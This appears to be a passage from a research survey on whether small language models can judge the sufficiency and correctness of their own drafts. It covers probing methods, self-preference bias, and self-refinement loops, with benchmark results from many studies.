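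Huq and colleagues ran several checks for such shortcuts. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.36, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33, so neither vocabulary nor the probes' flexibility explains the result. But the insufficient versions lack the relevant passage altogether, so a probe could still succeed by detecting whether any passage fits the question. The conflicting versions contain two nearly identical passages, so a probe could recognise them by detecting the repetition.

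Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made the relevance shortcut much harder to use. Each of their MuSiQue questions appears twice, once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with a needed paragraph replaced by the most similar one that lacks the necessary fact. A word-frequency classifier did no better than chance on these pairs. They then trained probes on MuSiQue and tested them, unchanged, on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions look plausible for their passages. Across six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.90. When they trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, it was between 0.84 and 0.90. This is good evidence that activations carry information about what is missing from a passage, beyond whether the passage is on topic.

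### A single direction

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method than logistic regression. They averaged the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable).

The result is a direction, v, in the space of activations. The score for a new question is the dot product of its activations with v scaled to length 1. A high score means the question is probably unanswerable.

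With Llama 3 8B, a trained probe detected 87% of unanswerable questions when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and the direction detected 84%. On other datasets, the share detected fell by an average of 30% for the trained probes of the two models tested, but by only 7% for the directions. This is probably because a trained probe has thousands of weights that can be adjusted to fit the quirks of one dataset, while a direction is a difference of averages and is less able to fit them.

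Lavi and colleagues checked 100 apparently misclassified questions by hand and found that 26 had the wrong label in the data.

The direction is much worse at detecting false assumptions. Its F1 score on questions that contain them was only 59–62%, even with a cut-off chosen for that dataset. This suggests it may be poor at catching drafts like the quick-boil one.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

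Huq and colleagues used activation patching, copying the activations at the probe's layer from one example into an example of another kind, and then applied probes to the later layers. When they replaced activations from a sufficient case with those from an insufficient or conflicting one, the later probes' outputs matched the pasted activations in more than 70% of cases in the instruction-trained models. This proves little by itself, because each layer passes most of its content on to the next, so later probes should detect what was inserted. Patching also substantially changed the wording of 63–83% of replies, but the pasted activations carry other information about the source example, so this doesn't isolate the effect of sufficiency.

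Lavi and colleagues instead added only their direction to the activations. Adding it at full strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it made them answer nearly all the answerable questions and about 80% of the unanswerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether a model declines, as expected, since the researchers chose it from many candidates for its power to make the model output "unanswerable". These results don't show that the model uses this direction to compute whether the context is sufficient, then answers or declines based on the result.

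Slobodkin and colleagues instead erased the difference that a linear probe could detect between answerable and unanswerable questions in the activations of Flan-UL2, a 20B model. Its F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The model was apparently using some of that information, although the erasure also made its answers to answerable questions slightly worse.

### A cut-off for each kind of question

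Probes also need a cut-off that suits the questions. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when four models should decline to answer, and tested each probe on a dataset it had not been trained on. Using the probes, Qwen3.5 9B and Granite 4.1 8B declined 94–99% of the mathematics questions and none of the SQuAD questions. Within each dataset, the probes nearly always ranked questions better than chance, so the main problem was the cut-off.

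A one-line instruction to decline when unsure worked better than the probes. Models given this instruction responded correctly in 58–66% of cases, compared with 52–61% for the probes and 32–43% for the plain prompt. A probe is therefore worth training only if the training questions are similar to those it will be used on.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on a Gemma 2 model that could tell whether a SQuAD passage contained the answer, with 85–90% accuracy. The probe also worked well on equations with missing values, but did badly at telling whether the model knew the age of a named person, who could be the actor Gerard Butler or someone unfamiliar. This failure matters more for self-written context, because a probe trained to detect gaps in a passage may miss gaps in the model's own knowledge.

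### Probes on text the model wrote

Nobody seems to have published a probe for whether a model's own background notes are sufficient. *Probing-RAG* (2024) comes close. It uses a small neural network to determine, from Gemma 2B's activations as it writes an answer, whether to search for more documents. This also tests sufficiency, but the model is writing an answer rather than background notes, and the system retrieves new information if the test fails.

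The dialogues in *Knowing When Not to Answer* mix the model's own text with supplied information. A user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, and the model replies to each. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient too early in 74–98% of conversations, typically by one or two messages. The model's own replies caused part of the problem, at least for Granite, where removing them raised the best AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. Probes trained on the dialogues did much better, but at any given point in the conversation they were no better than a word-frequency classifier on the user's messages.

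Simple features of the text can also predict correctness better than a probe when the model has written all of it. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions, which two frontier models judged as correct or incorrect. For the 4B model, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. An ordinary script could reject these fragments, but it would probably accept the quick-boil draft, which is complete and fluent.

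Activations can add information about correctness when the text reveals less. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't yet stated a result. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a word-frequency classifier. It also had some ability to distinguish between two answers to the same question, which is needed to choose between drafts. However, a language model trained to predict correctness from the text did better than the word-frequency classifier, and the probe didn't clearly beat that model across questions.

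Asking a model what it lacks may give a probe more information. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), Qwen3 models working on mathematics problems wrote questions to a teacher model. A probe predicted their final success best when it had the activations from both before and after the question. The teacher had not yet replied at either point. A script could have a model write down what its notes are missing and apply a probe before and after.

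Other probes detect false statements. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe to flag unsupported names and other entities as the model writes them. It might flag the invented rowing title in the notes on Sarah FitzGerald, but the quick-boil draft contains no invented entity for it to flag. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the activations of a model that only reads a finished response alongside the retrieved passages. A small model could reread its own notes in the same way, but it would have no independent passages to compare them with.

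The simplest option is to run an existing sufficiency probe on the finished notes, presented as if they were a supplied passage. But these probes are trained on labels that don't depend on whether the passage is true. In the data that Huq and colleagues built, the sufficient passages contain invented facts by design, so a perfect probe would learn to classify them as sufficient, and would probably do the same with the quick-boil draft.

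A more suitable probe would be trained on the model's own drafts, labelled for model-relative sufficiency. Li and colleagues used the same target when they trained a model's token probabilities. Training the probe would require at least a few hundred questions with known answers and several drafts for each.

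## How models judge text they wrote themselves

When a small model checks its own notes, the same weights produce both the notes and the judgment, which could make the judgment less reliable for three reasons. The gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also hide it. The model assigned high probability to the words it wrote, which may bias it toward approving them. And if the check happens in the same conversation as the draft, the model may continue from the draft instead of questioning it. Researchers have tested these explanations separately, mostly on answers and planted errors rather than background notes.

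### Two early measures of self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used two measures:

- P(True) is the probability, according to the model, that a given answer is correct. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True".
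- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before anyone has proposed an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, with an extra output layer, to predict the share that were correct.

Both measures generally improved with model size. Keeping only the answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5.

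Kadavath and colleagues expected models to have more trouble judging their own answers than human-written ones, because a model tends to find its own answers plausible. They found that models of every size could classify smaller models' answers more easily. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the writer's skill, as stronger models make more convincing mistakes. This is mildly encouraging for the use of small models to judge their own drafts.

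P(IK) also changed with added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The researchers also gave the model worked solutions to mathematics problems as hints, including wrong solutions it had written itself. P(IK) was lower with the wrong solutions than with the correct ones, but the wrong ones still partly misled the model. This is the study's closest test of self-written context, but the model was far larger than a small language model.

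### Overconfidence, self-preference and shared error

A model that judges its own drafts the same way it judges anyone else's can still wrongly accept one. The table gives made-up confidence scores for three judges that read drafts about the egg.

| Judge | Its own quick-boil draft | Another model's quick-boil draft | Another model's cool-water draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
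| Self-preferring | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Shares the error | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The overconfident judge still ranks the correct draft highest, so a cut-off of 0.9 solves the problem. The self-preferring judge ranks the other model's drafts correctly but adds a bonus to its own scores. Removing the signs of authorship or using a different judge could correct that. The judge that shares the error has the physics wrong, so it rejects the correct draft. Changing the cut-off or hiding authorship doesn't help, because the judge lacks a necessary fact or inference.

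Models can also be overconfident about text written by others. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six large models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. Three of the models got 23–35% right, where guessing would give 33%, and reported an average confidence of 73–88%. In five of the six models, confidence didn't rise with correctness, so even a well-chosen confidence cut-off would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With only three texts, the study can't show how common this is.

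### Mistakes the judge would also make

Earlier studies inferred self-preference from how often a model judging two replies voted for its own when the other was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, objected that the questions where the judge wrote the worse reply are also ones it finds hard, so it may be guessing. They took cases where the judge's reply had lost to a better one and replaced the judge's reply with a losing reply from another model. If authorship caused the votes, this swap should make the judge vote for the worse reply less often.

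The table shows four of the small judges. "Own reply" is the average probability, in per cent, that the judge gave to its own worse reply. "Excess" is how many percentage points higher this was than for another model's worse reply.

| Judge | Following instructions: own reply | Excess | Exam questions: own reply | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
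| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 6.8 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 | 33.9 | −5.9 |

When Qwen2.5 3B had answered an exam question wrongly, it favoured its own answer over a correct one slightly more than half the time. It favoured other models' wrong answers almost as often, so authorship hardly mattered. On the instruction task, the 0.5B and 1.5B models favoured their own worse replies 49–50% of the time, about what chance would give, and no more often than they favoured other models' worse replies. Across all 16 models, this control comparison with other models' answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was often larger in big models, reaching 19.3 points for Qwen2.5 72B on the exam questions.

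This is good evidence that small models misjudge their own drafts mainly because they lack knowledge or skill on the question, and that they would misjudge someone else's bad draft about as often. Gemma 2 9B is a clear exception on the instruction task, although other language models assigned the "better" and "worse" labels for that task.

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. That combination did not significantly beat two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model,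 Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude as a reviewer.

Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two small models that run on the same laptop have probably learned from much of the same web text, so their agreement on the quick-boil draft would be weak evidence that it is right.

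### Text that matches what the model expects

A model writes by choosing tokens it gives a fairly high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when it reads it back. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this low perplexity explains why models prefer their own text. They had eight models judge pairs of replies from conversations in which people had already chosen the better reply.

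GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 94.5% of cases where people preferred GPT-4's own reply, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other reply. This 52-point difference was the largest in the study. The two models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no self-preference by this measure.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by the gap in perplexity between the two replies. Vicuna 7B and three models with 12 or 13 billion parameters favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. At a given gap in perplexity, whether one of these models had written the reply itself had little effect on its preference. StableLM 7B showed no clear tendency to favour predictable text.

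Later work supports a link between familiarity and self-preference, but not the claim that familiarity is the whole cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how well judge models predicted replies from their own model family and from other families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for the same family and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. Predictable text may also be better text, so this doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference.

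There are three pieces of evidence against a purely familiarity-based explanation:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others in the same low range of perplexity. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks. For health questions, it was only 1.03.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's changed its score, although the text was identical.
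- In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which paired Chinese and English answers, a 14B judge's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. That would account for roughly 9–16% of the variation.

Results for small judges conflict. The 7B models that Wataoka and colleagues tested showed little or no self-preference. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that also take images as input and found relatively strong self-preference in Gemma 3 4B and two other models below 10 billion parameters.

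In the procedure, one model writes all the drafts, so a judge that overrated each of them by the same amount would be too lenient but would still rank them in the same order. Differences in familiarity between the drafts could be more harmful because they could change that order. The quick-boil draft uses stock phrases, so a judge that favours predictable text would favour it over the cool-water draft, and the later ranking by perplexity would repeat the bias.

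### Generated notes against outside passages

Showing a model an outside passage next to its own notes might expose a mistake in them. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the two conflict. They gave each model a question with two passages of similar length, one written by the model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. When the model read each passage alone, it gave two different answers, only one of which was correct.

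The table shows how often models with both passages gave the correct answer to questions that people had typed into Google.

| Model | Only the generated passage is right | Only the retrieved passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |

Llama 2 7B was tested on similar numbers of the two kinds of question, 1,423 and 1,381, so its overall accuracy was about 47%. Choosing one passage at random and answering from it alone would have given 50%, so the model had no useful ability to tell which passage to trust.

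A model can favour a passage it generated even when the passage contradicts the answer it gives without one. Tan and colleagues selected questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both the generated and retrieved passages. Llama 2 13B still followed its generated passage 70% of the time and the retrieved one 19%. Models also favoured passages that other models had generated, though usually less strongly than their own.

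The text's similarity to the question and its completeness seem to matter more. The generated passages repeated more of the question's wording than the retrieved ones did, and the preference for them grew as this gap widened. They were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut its articles into pieces of about 100 words. The researchers had Llama 2 13B write longer passages, then cut these down in a similar way. Among its answers that followed one of the two passages, the share that followed the generated one fell from about 80% to about 63%, even when the cut came at the end of a sentence.

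Self-written notes have both features, since the model writes them for one question and is supposed to make them complete. A script with access to an outside passage should therefore have the model answer from the passage and from the notes in separate prompts, then compare the answers. The comparison reveals any conflict between them, but the script needs another way to resolve it.

### A draft already in the conversation

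A model that can correct a mistake may still leave it uncorrected because it appears in the model's own reply. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

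1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after an error presented as its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

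Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often have corrected the error. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most standard datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that could begin a correction. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7–8 billion parameters, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates the model's turn from the user's. Steering the models along this direction made them correct more of the errors in their own turns.

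This effect is much less important for mistakes that models really make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models could mostly recognise the planted errors, but they often lack the knowledge to recognise natural ones, and moving the text to another turn doesn't supply it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a stronger separation with the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a large model. Some reviews took place in the session that had produced the work, and others in a fresh session. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for finding the planted errors.

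| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its 1.5-point difference from a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session was better than both. Song withdrew that claim after finding that it rested on the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run whose findings might not have been real model output.

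Even the remaining result is uncertain. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, but a program matched both against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have disadvantaged the English reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment tests the conversation's influence, not the effect of shared gaps in knowledge.

A fresh prompt is still the sensible default for the procedure. The script can present each draft as text from the user, without the request that produced it or any earlier verdict. This adds almost no work and shortens the prompt. It should help most when the model already knows enough to find the draft's mistake.

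### When checking is easier than writing

Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking has an advantage over writing, because larger models were better at judging answers even though the answers they judged were presumably better too. The argument is familiar from mathematics. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

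The advantage depends on having something to check against. A program can run code against its tests. A short proof contains every step a reader needs to verify. If one sentence of a draft puts a liquid's boiling point at 90 °C and another puts it at 95 °C under the same conditions, a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing any physics.

A reader usually can't check a background fact from the text alone. For example, a reader can't tell from a well-written paragraph about Sarah FitzGerald's rowing career whether she was a world champion in rowing or squash. A judge has to know the answer or look it up, and a model that knew it would probably not have written the paragraph. However, if the model knew the fact but failed to recall it while writing, reading the finished text might help it remember.

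Models that answer questions poorly also tend to judge answers poorly. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between their own answer and another model's when exactly one was correct. Across models, the correlation between accuracy in answering and accuracy in judging was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual exam questions and 0.90 for programming. Larger models tend to be better at both, so these correlations alone don't show that the same gap in knowledge makes a model both answer and judge a given question wrongly.

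Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning at length before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for question difficulty and found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step helped inconsistently and often made Qwen models do worse. Longer reasoning can help a judge find a faulty step, but it can also produce a longer defence of a false belief. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) found that self-review without outside feedback helped GPT-3.5 on questions that invite common misconceptions but hurt it on questions that require combining facts.

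Missing information may be especially hard to notice, yet a sufficiency check is meant to find it. In Song's fresh-session reviews, Claude found 48% of the planted factual errors, 37% of the contradictions and only 19% of the important omissions. Unlike a false sentence, an omission leaves nothing in the text to react to, so the judge has to know what belongs there.

Claude helped draft Song's own manuscript, and a fresh session then found 15 errors in it, including numbers that disagreed between the abstract and the tables. That session missed wrong author names in seven of the 15 references, three of which listed invented co-authors. A later session found them when it concentrated on the references. A reviewer can find conflicting numbers by reading the manuscript, but has to look up the cited paper to recognize an invented co-author.

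## What self-reflection loops gain and lose

A small model often approves its own bad drafts because it lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with them. The procedure uses that verdict to decide whether to revise the draft again or stop, so the model must also be able to improve the drafts it rejects, and the loop must stop on a good one. Researchers have tested such loops mostly on answers to mathematics problems and exam questions, not on background notes.

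### Two algorithms

Most current loops resemble one of two methods from 2023. The first, *Self-Refine* (2023), uses a single model M with three prompts and no training:

1. The model answers the input x. In symbols, y₀ = M(p ‖ x), where p is the prompt for a first answer and ‖ joins two texts.
2. The model reads its latest output and writes feedback on it.
3. The model reads the output and the feedback, and writes a new version.
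4. The script repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping condition applies.

In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The feedback is that the first reply gave no information about the sport, and the model then writes a more engaging reply. Self-reflection loops typically stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the output stops improving, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

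*Reflexion* (2023) was a method for tasks where something outside the model reports success or failure, such as a simulated household or a set of tests for a program:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. The environment returns a score, often just "success" or "failure".
3. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The script stores the reflection and puts it in the context for the next attempt.

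The original paper reported gains of 22 points on household tasks after 12 rounds, 20 points on multi-step questions and up to 11 points on Python programming. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a later version for smart homes that keeps at most three reflections and drops the oldest first.

The self-writing procedure revises text as Self-Refine does and stops on a verdict as Reflexion does, but the verdict comes from the model instead of the environment. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes do worse after trying. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) recounts that they also showed that reported gains often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is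 right can't lower accuracy, because it never revises a right answer.

### The arithmetic of stopping

Call a draft adequate if it leads the model to the right answer, and let r be the share of drafts that are adequate. The judge accepts adequate drafts at rate t and inadequate ones at rate f. If the script keeps drawing drafts until the judge accepts one, the probability that the accepted draft is adequate is

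P = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

The table uses r = 0.4 and three invented judges.

| Judge | t | f | Accepted drafts that are adequate | Average number of drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Discerning | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 3.8 |

The lenient judge accepts nearly everything and barely improves on the 0.40 of a random draft. The strict judge rejects half of the good drafts but does as well as the discerning one, because only the ratio t/f matters. In odds form, P/(1 − P) = r/(1 − r) × t/f. On a local machine, where extra drafts take only time and electricity, it can make sense to set a high cut-off and reject many drafts.

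The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula. A longer loop makes the judge more likely to accept some draft, but it doesn't make the accepted draft any better.

All this assumes that the drafts are independent, so that each has the same chance r of being adequate whatever came before it. Real drafts for one question come from the same weights, and a model that gets the physics of boiling wrong in one draft will probably get it wrong in all of them. In the extreme case, the model always writes adequate notes for 40 questions out of 100 and never does for the other 60. With the discerning judge and up to five drafts per question, practically all of the 40 get through. The judge accepts each inadequate draft with probability 0.2, so 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the other 60 also get through. The accepted notes are then about 40 good sets and 40 bad ones, and P falls from 0.76 to 0.50. With no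 limit on rounds, P falls to 0.40, the same as with no judge.

A limit on rounds therefore protects quality as well as saving time. Extra rounds do less damage if the judge rejects the same mistake each time it appears.

Dependence between drafts can also help. If the feedback is good, r rises with each round, which is the reason to revise a draft instead of writing a new one.

### Loops that stop at once

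Mirzaei ran Reflexion without any outside score on 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). After each attempt, Mirzaei prompted the model to say whether its final answer was correct, and the model reflected and retried only if it replied "INCORRECT".

Qwen2.5 1.5B called its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried, even though more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. This made t and f both 1 in the formula, so P equaled r. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions.

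The problem didn't show in the final scores. Reflexion looked like one of the better methods for the 1.5B model because it used little more compute than a single answer. Mirzaei recommends that researchers always report how often such a loop runs, and anyone who builds the self-writing procedure should log the same number. The result comes from one judging prompt, though, and other wording might have produced more rejections.

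Much larger models also stop early. ChatGPT-4o approved its first answer more than 85% of the time on each of the three datasets in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* On PubMedQA, which asks about abstracts of research papers, 29.2% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every answer it rejected was wrong, it must have approved at least about half of its wrong answers.

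The loop made little difference to accuracy in that study. On MedQA, ChatGPT-4o gained 1.0 points and the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini gained 1.2. On PubMedQA, they lost 1.8 and 2.0 points. On HeadQA, a set of 244 Spanish exam questions, ChatGPT-4o lost 0.8 points, which is two questions, and the smaller model's score didn't change. ChatGPT-4o-mini retried more often, especially on MedQA, but its accuracy went up and down from step to step instead of climbing.

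### Detecting, locating and correcting

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, split self-correction into the abilities to detect that an answer is wrong, locate the mistake, and correct it. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tested each model on its own wrong answers. The last four columns give percentages of those wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected with a hint about where the error was | Corrected within three rounds |
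|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

GPT-3.5 accepted 18.5% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku accepted 89.9%, so both values of f in the worked example, 0.2 and 0.9, occur in practice. But Li didn't measure t, because every answer in the test was wrong. GPT-3.5 may be good at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may reject right answers nearly as often as wrong ones.

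Claude corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, apparently by solving the problem again without noticing what had been wrong. A loop that revises only when the model detects an error would lose most of those corrections. A loop that always revises would keep them but might also change right answers to wrong ones, and this design couldn't measure how often that happens. The three-round figures probably also overstate performance, since Li seems to credit each model with its best round, which a script can't identify without knowing the answer.

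Li concludes that self-written hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with them. Hints roughly halved the success rate of the other two models. Bad criticism may harm notes in a similar way, in which case simply asking for a new draft would be better.

Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the 95% interval for its correction rate (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates.

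### Rewriting or trying again

In a loop, a model writes several times as much text as it would for a single answer, and writing more tends to raise accuracy by itself. Mirzaei therefore compared loops with a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens, which is to answer the question several times with some randomness and keep the most common answer.

1. For each question, the model writes 16 independent solutions. From these, Mirzaei calculated the accuracy and average cost of voting with anywhere from 1 to 16 solutions, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens.
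2. The cost of a loop is every token it generates, including critiques, reflections and verdicts.
3. The curve gives the accuracy that voting reaches at exactly that cost.
4. A statistical test compares the two on the same 150 questions and corrects for the number of methods tested.

Mirzaei tested seven methods with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, and four of them with the 7B model, for a total of 36 comparisons. No method was significantly better than voting. In ten comparisons, the method was significantly worse than voting after a correction within each pairing of model and benchmark, and two of these results remained significant after a correction across all 36. The paper's introduction and discussion still give the count as six instead of ten, because they predate the addition of the 7B model.

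In 18 of the comparisons, a model inspected its own work, and it scored below voting every time, by 2.4 to 14.1 points. These comparisons cover three methods: Self-Refine, asking the model to pick the best of its own solutions, and a version of Reflexion that Mirzaei forced to retry three times. They exclude Reflexion with its normal stopping rule, which scored from 1.5 points below voting to 3.9 points above it.

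The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Voting" is the accuracy of repeated sampling at the cost of the loop to its left.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting | Forced Reflexion | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
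| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

The self-reflection loops compare poorly even with a single answer, not just with voting. In five of the six rows, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer after three rounds of criticism and rewriting, while using about five to six times as much compute. The rewrites either didn't affect whether answers were correct or broke as many as they fixed. Forced Reflexion never beat a single answer. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since the 1.5B model's normal Reflexion runs were effectively single answers, yet scored 74.0 and 46.0, compared with 72.0 and 47.3 for the actual single-answer runs.

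Mirzaei limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so long MATH-500 solutions were cut off and counted as wrong. This happened to as many as 16% of answers for one method. Voting suffers less because only some of the solutions have to finish. When Mirzaei repeated the 7B comparison on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had finished, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Picking the best solution went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it. Mirzaei also ran each randomised method only once, so the true uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals.

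Mathematics may also be an unfair test of criticism. The answer is a single value, so any change risks making a right answer wrong, whereas notes can improve gradually. Feedback such as "this never mentions cooking time" gives the model something specific to add. Mirzaei makes a similar point and notes that majority voting is impossible with paragraphs of prose.

In the self-writing procedure, the script can avoid that last problem by having the model answer the question once from each draft and then keeping the most common answer. This needs no judge, revision or ranking, and it works whenever answers are short enough to compare, except when most of the drafts lead to the same wrong answer.

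### Choosing or counting

The best-of-eight method tests the model's judging separately from its rewriting. The model writes eight solutions, then sees them all in one prompt and picks the one most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight solutions, so only the selection method differed. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of a single random solution from the pool of 16.

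| Model and benchmark | Random solution | Model's choice | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Counting beat choosing by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3B. At 7B the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. The smaller models would have done about as well by picking at random. The 1.5B model nearly did pick at random, since it chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time.

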